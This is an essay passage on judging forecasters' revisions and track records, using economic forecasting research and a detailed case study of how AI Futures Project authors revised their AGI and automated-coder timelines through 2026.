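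In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) ran this kind of test on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 cases. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) found that forecasters took in news slowly, as if they disliked making large, rapid changes. A pundit known for one view of AI also has a reason to avoid large changes, because several small ones attract less attention.

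This complicates the finding that good forecasters move in small steps. Someone who goes from 10% to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on a question about AI may be responding to evidence that built up gradually, or may have seen enough to justify 30% at the start and been reluctant to say so. We can't tell which from one series of forecasts, for the same reason that the politician's observer could rationally keep going up. If the same person's successive revisions tend to go in the same direction on many unrelated questions, reluctance becomes the better explanation.

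Many tests use the average forecast of a group, and those results don't carry over to its members. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare the average forecast's eventual error with its latest revision. In the simplest model they consider, a share λ of the forecasters miss the news in any period and the rest take it in fully, which gives

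outcome − average forecast = λ/(1 − λ) × latest revision + error

Suppose news arrives that should raise everyone's inflation forecast from 2% to 4%, and each quarter half of the forecasters who haven't yet noticed it do so. The average forecast goes to 3%, then 3.5%, then 3.75%. After the first quarter it has risen by one point and is still one point too low, so the coefficient is 1. The average underreacts for a year or more, although every forecaster who saw the news responded correctly. For US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a positive coefficient, and in this model its size implies that forecasters went six to seven months between updates.

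Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, compared average and individual forecasts using 188,639 growth forecasts from 36 countries. Average forecasts had a λ of about 0.4 close to the end of the forecast year, and were substantially slower to adjust than individual ones. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news while the consensus underreacts. So if a panel's median forecast for AI rises in survey after survey, that shows the median is slow to adjust, and a reader could reasonably expect another rise, but it doesn't show that any particular member of the panel leans toward optimism or pessimism.

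An individual's forecast may also stay the same because revising it takes effort. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, find that professionals change their inflation forecasts infrequently and by large amounts, and explain this partly by a fixed burden that comes with any revision, whatever its size. For a writer, that burden might be the week it takes to redo an analysis. The movement test allows for this, because a person who publishes only every second change of mind still satisfies the equation. A year's gap between published numbers is therefore weak evidence of stubbornness, unless the writer kept commenting on the subject and repeating the old number.

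Repeated revisions in one direction can also come from one long surprise. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports that forecasters do not, and attributes this to changes in the structure of the economy that nobody could have foreseen. The faster AI progress that began in 2024 could have led a sensible forecaster to revise repeatedly in one direction, and the same person's revisions when progress slows would be more informative.

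### Several people, the same news

All these tests need a lot of data because they work without anyone knowing how strong the evidence was. A grader can avoid part of that problem by comparing how several people revise their forecasts after the same event. Under Bayes' rule, new odds equal old odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the strength of the evidence. People who agree on that strength should multiply their odds by the same number, however far apart they began.

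In the invented example below, five people forecast whether AI will do most software work by 2030. They first see a benchmark result that is three times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no, and then a disappointing trial in real companies that is half as likely if the answer is yes.

| Person | At first | After the benchmark | After the trial | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
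| Ana | 50% | 75% | 60% | 3, then 0.5 |
| Ben | 10% | 25% | 14% | 3, then 0.5 |
| Chloe | 1% | 3% | 1.5% | 3, then 0.5 |
| Dev | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1, then 1 |
| Eva | 80% | 88% | 93% | 1.8, then 1.8 |

Chloe and Ana responded equally to the benchmark result, even though Chloe moved by only two points and Ana by 25, so Chloe's small revision isn't a sign of stubbornness. Ben and Dev began with the same forecast, and only their revisions show the difference between them. Dev behaves like a permanent pessimist about speed. Eva would score well on how often she revises and how small her steps are, but she behaves like a permanent optimist about speed because she treats both good and bad news as support for fast progress. One event wouldn't have revealed this, so the comparison needs news that points in both directions.

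Some evidence suggests that such comparisons would work on real people. Augenblick and Rabin found that volunteers who revised their forecasts more than others on one event tended to do so on other events too. The comparisons should use events that nobody could miss, because a failure to revise after such news is hard to put down to inattention. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that the usual sluggishness of economic forecasts largely disappeared just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, presumably because every forecaster noticed them.

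Dev may still be justified in not revising his forecast if he fully expected the benchmark result whether or not AI was going to take over software work, because the result would then give him no evidence either way. To test this, the grader can ask everyone beforehand how likely the result is in each case, as Tetlock did with his experts, and compare each person's revision with their own answers. If Dev said in advance that the result would be surprising unless AI was going to take over software work, he can't justify staying at 10%.

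The grader should also collect the revisions privately, because forecasters who copy each other will look equally responsive, and Nordhaus and Durlauf saw possible signs that forecasters move towards a consensus. Even then, the comparison only shows who differs from the group. If the whole group underrates the same kind of evidence, the revisions will agree, and the error will appear only when the questions resolve.

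## How forecasters have revised their AI timelines

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have made AGI forecasts since 2018 and given reasons for most of them. They have moved their dates earlier, then later, then earlier again, and a reader can check what they were responding to each time.

### AI 2027 and the dates behind it

*AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the group had seen no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

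The 2027 in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's *mode*, the single most likely year for AGI, though many readers took it for the date the team expected. His *median*, the date by which he thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, was later. For example, someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and the rest to later years has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". Others on the team had later medians, and one of them suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

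The group forecasts several milestones, which news reports often mix up:

- An *automated coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *AGI*, as the group uses the word, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

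The table's AGI forecasts up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The rest come from the group's three later updates: *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main stated reasons |
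|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: early dates from the group's own models |
| AGI | July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a talk with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in the scenario. Lifland: first results from a new model |
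| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with personal adjustments |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| AGI | November 2026 | No median stated | No median stated | METR's report. The authors' chances for the end of 2027 ranged from 35% to 65% |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The new model |
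| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a strong new Claude model |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | Not stated | The same model |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's report |

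Before 2025, nearly all revisions were toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. (The first two are inferred from the chance he gave human-level AI by 2040, and the third was for a "point of no return", which may not be the same as AGI.) Lifland went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, after he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and to 2032 by December 2024. A reader at that point could have suspected that both men were only able to shorten their timelines.

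In the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, because the time horizon had been growing faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought full automation of coding would require, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that second change alone brings his date for full automation forward by about six months. Anyone can check the doubling time against METR's data, but the required time horizon depends on his impression of a model.

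The August changes were small by comparison, and the group reported feeling "somewhat more confident" because three methods had given similar dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased toward inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, though Lifland had already seen some.

### Grading the scenario

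In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they consider those figures worse guides.

The individual predictions varied a good deal in accuracy. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on the SWE-bench software test by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace of a central path in the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error.

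Kokotajlo and Lifland then used the grade to make a new forecast. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This is a sensible way to learn from a missed forecast because it measures how far off the old prediction was.

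By August the group put the pace at 70–90%. It had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the improvement may come from grading a different set of predictions. The group said its largest error was its prediction about public concern over AI. It also admitted that China did not seem to have centralised its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

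The scenario can score much worse on a different measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with OpenAI and Google data on the research tasks their staff actually give to AI. At 80% success, the tasks in the scenario are more than 100 times longer than the ones AI completes inside either company. Both results can be correct, because METR's benchmark uses tasks that a computer can mark, and real research is messier. The 65% and the later figures describe progress on what is easy to measure.

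### The revision of November 2026

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October 2026, at the company's invitation. They used an index that combines many test results into one score. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the score of Anthropic's models had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

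From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. That figure is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. The speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which surprised them. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts.

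Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher became at least a year earlier. Lifland's forecast moved much further. In August he expected an automated coder, normally the earlier milestone, in January 2030, but in November he thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely by the end of 2027.

If the speed-up of 1.7 is right, their model supports a revision that large. When the group kept only simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of just 1.2 in May, the median date was later. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. "Likely in 2027" is more cautious than the February 2027 median.

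But filtering the simulations treats the 1.7 as known, when it is an estimate based on another estimate and a guess. Suppose METR would have reached its conclusion 90% of the time if the true figure was 1.7 or more, and 10% of the time if it was lower. That conclusion is then nine times as likely in the first case, which raises a 4% probability to only 27%. For the probability to reach 50%, METR would have to reach the same conclusion less than 4% of the time when the true figure was lower. That seems unlikely, since METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

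The 4% came from a model, though, and forecasters who doubt their model should start with a higher number. Someone who started at 15% would reach 61% on the same evidence. A true figure of 1.4 would also justify moving dates earlier, but by less. So the revision is about the right size for forecasters who never fully trusted their model and too large for those who fully trusted it. In August, Lifland had allowed for unknown mistakes in the model, but he did so by moving his dates later.

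The surprise also reversed an earlier revision. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models had, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's contribution to software research was behind the scenario's pace. Nine months later, a closely related measure was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the contribution grew very quickly or nobody can measure it well yet, and probably both.

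### Relying on one partly redacted report

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single source of their revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions but warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

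Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the extra speed. Cotra works at METR but had seen only the public version. Outsiders have to take METR's attribution on trust, and the conclusion that AI is improving itself, not just that Anthropic is improving faster, depends on it.

If METR misjudged AI's share, all six authors' forecasts are too early for the same reason, so their agreement doesn't make that error less likely. The simpler extrapolations don't provide much of an independent check, because at least two of them use Anthropic's own figures on how much its staff rely on AI.

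Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that the speed-up could also come from faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR didn't rule this out, though it did rule out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as a large cause. One published model predicts that doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would produce a 1.24-fold speed-up with no extra help from AI. Some of this has probably happened, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

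Tadepalli also doubts the required productivity gains. Cotra calculates that AI must make each researcher perhaps ten times faster to double overall progress, and Anthropic's staff reported about twelve times in informal polls. Tadepalli replies that even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up, their answers implied a gain of about 1.3 times. That question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so 1.3 is probably too low, but the gap between 1.3 and 12 shows how little anyone knows about the productivity gain, on which the November forecast depends.

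Tadepalli first wrote a post largely confirming METR's findings but changed position within about two weeks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the group's revision goes in the right direction but somewhat too far, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he asks why anyone needed the report, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. On that view, the November jump includes revisions the forecasters should have made in September.

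### The expert panel and the chart of individuals

Large groups have changed their forecasts much less, at least up to the spring of 2026. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On the scale they used, credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
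|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over nine months, 74% of experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. The large changes were split almost evenly between rises and falls, even though everyone had lived through the same news. Some of that must be noise. The averages still hide one clear shift among superforecasters, whose most common first choice went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

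The question is about the size of AI's impact, so the answers don't show whether anyone's date for AGI moved, or whether they expect the impact to be good. In the same spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, put the date at 2050. Kokotajlo's median that spring was about 2029, under a somewhat more demanding definition.

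The best overview of how individuals changed their dates is a chart that one forecaster made in April 2026. It covers people who had published at least two AGI forecasts with a date and some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, most of those who revised their dates moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford; only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

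The chart combines forecasts that use different definitions of AGI, as its author admits. Some people mean a superhuman coder, others mean the automation of 99% of remote work, and some changed their definition between forecasts. A person who switches from the harder milestone to the easier one will seem to expect AGI sooner even if their views haven't changed. The author also rounded the forecasts to four dates and had to guess some of the uncertainty ranges. The direction of each wave is probably right, because so many people moved together, but the chart can't show how far any of them moved. It also leaves out people who never revise, since they have no reason to publish a second forecast.

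### Shared news or herding

When many forecasters revise their timelines in the same direction in the same months, they may be responding to the same evidence or copying each other. Greenblatt's posts show how shared evidence could do this. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that progress would be very fast that year and that AI might complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. Progress turned out only somewhat faster than before. Early in 2026 the news favored shorter timelines, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two successive rounds of new models that beat Greenblatt's expectations. Anyone who followed the same results would have had reason to lengthen their timelines and then shorten them, without talking to other forecasters.

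They talk to each other, however, and are open about it. Lifland attributes his mid-2024 move to 2035 at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. In August 2026 he used a longer doubling time than his own reading of the data suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. All three commented on Cotra's post about the METR report before it came out. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became the fifth forecaster to announce a strong shift towards shorter timelines, but this added little independent evidence because it was based on the same report.

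Deferring to well-informed colleagues can make each person's forecast more accurate, but it makes the group's agreement less informative. Privately collected forecasts could help show whether forecasters were responding to new evidence or copying each other, but nobody seems to have collected any just after the METR report. Mowshowitz and Tadepalli disagreed, which at least suggests that people who read the report could still reach their own conclusions.

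### The charge of moving the goalposts

In 2025, when the group moved its forecast dates later, journalists described the change as a retreat. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called this "backpedaling", and the Guardian ran a headline saying that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for humanity's possible destruction.

The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident of 2027, and that several articles had compared its old mode with its new median. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years. Counting from the 2027 in the title makes the shift look like three and a half. The group conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians prominently. Its complaint about the arithmetic is fair, but a group that keeps a year in its title after its lead author's median has moved should expect readers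 to take that year as the forecast.

Forecasters can revise a forecast without moving the goalposts if the old one stays on record and still counts. The group has kept its old dates public and graded them, which is more than most pundits do. The charge fits better with a change it made in August 2026, when it began to give dates that assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its supplementary materials had previously implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, although the group hadn't thought much about the point and some members were already assuming there would be none. The new condition is reasonable and the group stated it in advance, but if little happens in 2027 after even a modest slowdown, the group can blame the slowdown rather than its forecast. The milestones are also hard to check, because no company is likely to test whether it would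 rather fire all its researchers than do without AI.

Tadepalli makes a different accusation, that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". There is too little on record to judge most of those who reacted to the METR report. The charge is hard to sustain against Kokotajlo and Lifland, because they spent most of 2025 moving their timelines later in response to disappointing results.

Forecasters who revise in both directions can still be mildly biased about the speed of AI progress. Since November 2020, Kokotajlo's medians have all fallen between 2027 and the end of 2030, so he has responded to evidence within a narrow range in which AGI is always a few years off. Lifland's medians have ranged between 2031 and 2060, and in August 2026 his 80% range for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so wide that a shift of a few years is unremarkable. The revisions also don't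 show which dates were accurate. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the forecasts of early 2025 will look better than the more heavily researched ones of January 2026. If none has arrived by 2035, all the revisions since 2022 will have been small movements around a date that was far too early.

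## How much evidence separates skill from luck

Forecasters can be judged only on resolved questions, and over a short run of them the worse forecaster can score better. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists several sources' forecasts for each game of baseball's 2019 World Series, which the Washington Nationals won by four games to three. One source is an imaginary fan who gave the Nationals a 60–80% chance in every game. The fan's Brier score works out at 0.27 (lower is better), while FiveThirtyEight, a professional forecasting site, and the betting odds both scored 0.30. Someone who said 50% every time would have beaten all three. The fan had no skill, but always favoured the team that happened to win more of the seven games.

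### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* between two forecasters is the probability the first gave to what happened, divided by the probability the second gave. Suppose Mara forecasts 70% for every event and Tom forecasts 50%. Each event that happens multiplies the ratio of Mara's probability to Tom's by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If seven of ten unrelated events happen, the ratio is 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Mara by 2.3 to 1.

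To find how many questions it takes to reach a given ratio, take logarithms, so that the evidence adds up instead of multiplying. If 70% of such events really do happen, the average question adds

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.236 − 0.153 = 0.082

Evidence of 20 to 1 is enough to move a reader from 50% to 95%. The natural log of 20 is 3.00, so at 0.0823 per question, reaching that much evidence takes about 36 questions.

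For rare events the number is far higher. If one forecaster says 2%, the other says 1%, and 2% is right, the average question adds

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.01386 − 0.00995 = 0.0039

so it takes about 765 questions. Only about 15 of those events would happen, and a few more or fewer would change the verdict.

| True rate, stated by the better forecaster | The other forecaster says | Questions for expected evidence of 20 to 1 |
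|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 10 |
| 90% | 70% | 26 |
| 70% | 50% | 36 |
| 70% | 60% | 139 |
| 2% | 1% | 765 |

Large disagreements are cheap to settle and small ones are expensive. Halving the gap between 70% and 50% nearly quadruples the number of questions.

These figures are averages, and luck can still distort the comparison. After 36 questions, the evidence for Mara reaches 20 to 1 slightly less than half the time, and it favours Tom about 9% of the time. If 60% of the events happen, Mara and Tom will stay nearly level over hundreds of questions, although both are wrong by ten percentage points.

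### Questions that move together

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which AI questions seldom are, since benchmark scores, revenue and adoption all depend on the same few models. If every pair of n questions has a correlation of ρ, their average result varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is 30/9.7, or about three. Asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because 300 of them would count as 3.3, and no number of them could ever count as more than 1/ρ. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 30 questions to about eight.

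Suppose that AI has fast years, when 77% of milestones arrive on time, and equally likely slow years, when 23% do. This gives the questions in any one year a correlation of about 0.3. A permanent optimist about speed says 80% to everything. A second forecaster, who knows the long-run average but not what kind of year is coming, says 50%. In a fast year, 23 of 30 milestones arrive on time. If you multiply the likelihood ratios as if the questions were independent, you get evidence of about 80 to 1 for the optimist. The correct figure is about 2 to 1, because the optimist was sure the year would be fast, the other forecaster gave that an even chance, and the 30 results mostly show just that the year was fast. In a slow year, the same mistake would give about 80 to 1 for a permanent pessimist who always says 20%.

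The four AI results that surprised everyone in the 2022 tournament raise the same problem. Multiplying the probabilities favours the domain experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. If the questions had a correlation of 0.3, they would count as about two independent questions, and the ratio would fall to about 9 to 1. If all four were one event, it would be about 3 to 1.

A few years of fast progress make everyone who tends to predict it look skilled, whether or not they are, and a stall would do the same for every sceptic.

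### When a correct extreme forecast is a bad sign

The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that one spectacular success can indicate poor judgment, although people often treat it as proof of insight.

The field data came from the Wall Street Journal's survey of about 50 economists, from July 2002 to July 2005. According to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, an outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with a better record on extreme outcomes had a worse record overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

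Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the survey after predicting high inflation when most people expected it to be low. He had visited a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that people must have money to spend. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

An example shows why this happens. Suppose the pace of AI progress varies from year to year around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and every forecaster gets a hint that equals the true figure plus an error with the same standard deviation. Because half of the variation in the hints is error, the best forecast is half the hint. A careful forecaster will therefore predict a boom of +2 only after a hint of +4, while an overreactor, who takes hints at face value, will predict the same boom after a hint of +2.

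If a boom of +2 comes, there is a 2.3% chance that the careful forecaster predicted one at least that large, and a 50% chance that the overreactor did. The overreactor is therefore about 22 times as likely to become famous for predicting it, although the overreactor's average squared error is twice the careful forecaster's.

Better information also makes a forecaster more likely to predict the boom. A third forecaster, whose hints have half the usual error and who weighs them properly, would predict it 16% of the time, seven times as often as the careful forecaster but a third as often as the overreactor. Telling insight from recklessness requires looking at false alarms as well as the correct call, because the overreactor predicts a boom that large about one year in 13, and the well-informed forecaster about one year in 79.

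The result depends on several conditions:

- The evidence is noisy. Denrell contrasts trading stocks with the Olympic 100 metres, where nobody wins without skill.
- Forecasters differ more in how boldly they use their information than in how good it is.
- The consensus is about right on average, so that people who stray far from it are usually wrong.

 

The condition about the consensus matters most for AI. In the tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, forecasters closer to the consensus tended to be more accurate. But forecasts of AI capability since 2022 have mostly been too low, and when the consensus is too low, someone who always forecasts far above it will be right repeatedly, even without good judgment.

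The field data are also thin. A reviewer at Daily Speculations objects that they cover just three years of forecasts. The reviewer also argues that the reported correlation of 0.53 between the measure of extreme forecasts and average error is partly built in, because people who make many extreme forecasts will naturally have large errors. That link is the mechanism Denrell and Fang describe, so the objection doesn't count against their theory, but it does make the survey a weak independent test of it. The results of their two laboratory experiments were consistent with the theory. Denrell goes further than this evidence allows when he says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all".

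### How selection hides the misses

The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning in 2006 of a housing bust and a deep recession. Keohane lists three later predictions that were wrong. In October 2008 Roubini predicted that the authorities would have to close the markets for a week or two, which didn't happen. In January 2009 he said oil would stay below $40 all year, and it ended the year just under $80. That March he said the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600, and it closed the year above 1,115. All three predictions were too pessimistic, which suggests a bias, though Keohane chose them to make a point and Roubini's full record might look better.

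Audiences rarely see such a list. Denrell reports that in follow-up laboratory studies, people remembered the successes of forecasters who made wild bets that paid off, although those forecasters were the worst predictors on average. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* warns that forecaster-of-the-year prizes could go to "a procession of cranks".

Selection can also make a sound forecast look foolish. Denrell gives the example of people who thought Elvis or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. They were probably being sensible, but others quote them only because these musicians did succeed, and nobody quotes the same forecast about the thousands of bands that failed.

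*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme events discredits skilful forecasters when the evidence is noisy. If graders look only at the disasters that happened, as the paper puts it, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." Suppose 3 of 100 feared AI accidents occur. A forecaster who gave each of the 100 a 90% chance has a Brier score of 0.01 on those three, where lower is better, while one who gave each a 3% chance scores 0.94. Over all 100, the first forecaster scores 0.79 and the second scores 0.03.

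Even if fame and forgetting play no part, a large enough crowd will contain impressive records by luck. If 1,000 people toss coins to answer ten yes-or-no questions, about 11 of them will get at least nine right. Someone who picks a guru after seeing the results will pick one of those 11. If only one person in 1,000 has real skill, identifying that person at odds of 20 to 1 takes evidence of about 20,000 to 1. In the comparison between 70% and 50%, that raises the number of independent questions needed from 36 to about 120.

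### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

Forecasting skill lasts, but less reliably than a league table suggests. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that among Good Judgment Project members who stated probabilities, rankings in successive seasons correlated at 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for the next. Among those who traded in prediction markets, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. All four are lower than the 0.65 that Slate Star Codex gives for the same project, but the studies differ in whom they include and how they score.

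When the researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves of about 56, the correlation between scores on the two halves was 0.74. By the standard formula relating a test's reliability to its length, ten questions per half would give a correlation of only about 0.34, and a correlation of 0.9 would require nearly 180 per half.

Another weakness of a random split is that both halves come from the same years. If AI progressed quickly in those years, a permanent optimist about its speed would do well on both halves and look reliably skilled. A fairer test compares periods in which AI progressed at different speeds.

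Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, asked how many results it takes before a record becomes useful. They studied volunteers who chose which of 188 geopolitical questions to answer. After every ten questions resolved, up to 80, they used what they knew about each volunteer to predict accuracy on the questions still open. At first, intelligence tests and similar measures were useful guides. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance, which included how many forecasts a person had made, was a better guide. Until about 40 had resolved, the number of forecasts predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did. Adding the record clearly improved the statistical model only after about 60 questions had resolved.

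The volunteers' accuracy on the first 94 questions correlated at 0.36 with their accuracy on the other 94. In a second season, with paid participants, the correlation was 0.54. One likely reason for the difference is that the volunteers answered only 14 questions each on average, while the paid participants answered 55.

How graders combine the scores also matters. After 80 questions, a simple average explained 34% of the differences in people's later accuracy. A method that gives more weight to the questions that best separate good forecasters from bad ones, and adjusts for how early each forecast was made, explained 57%.

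In Tetlock's 2005 study, the correlation between experts' scores on short-term and long-term questions was 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. The correlations between questions inside and outside an expert's field were lower, at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. A good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks is therefore some reason to trust a person's forecast for 2040, and a weaker reason to trust their views on another subject.

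### Keeping score as results arrive

Readers usually check a commentator's record after each new model and tend to announce a verdict when the record looks decisive, rather than fixing the number of questions in advance. In simulations, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, found that when users could stop early like this, common tests wrongly declared one forecaster better up to 15% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

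Their remedy is to treat the comparison as a series of bets. A grader starts with £1 and repeatedly stakes the whole sum against the claim that Tom forecasts at least as well as Mara, at odds that can't make money on average if the claim is true. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the grader checks. The running total is called an *e-value*.

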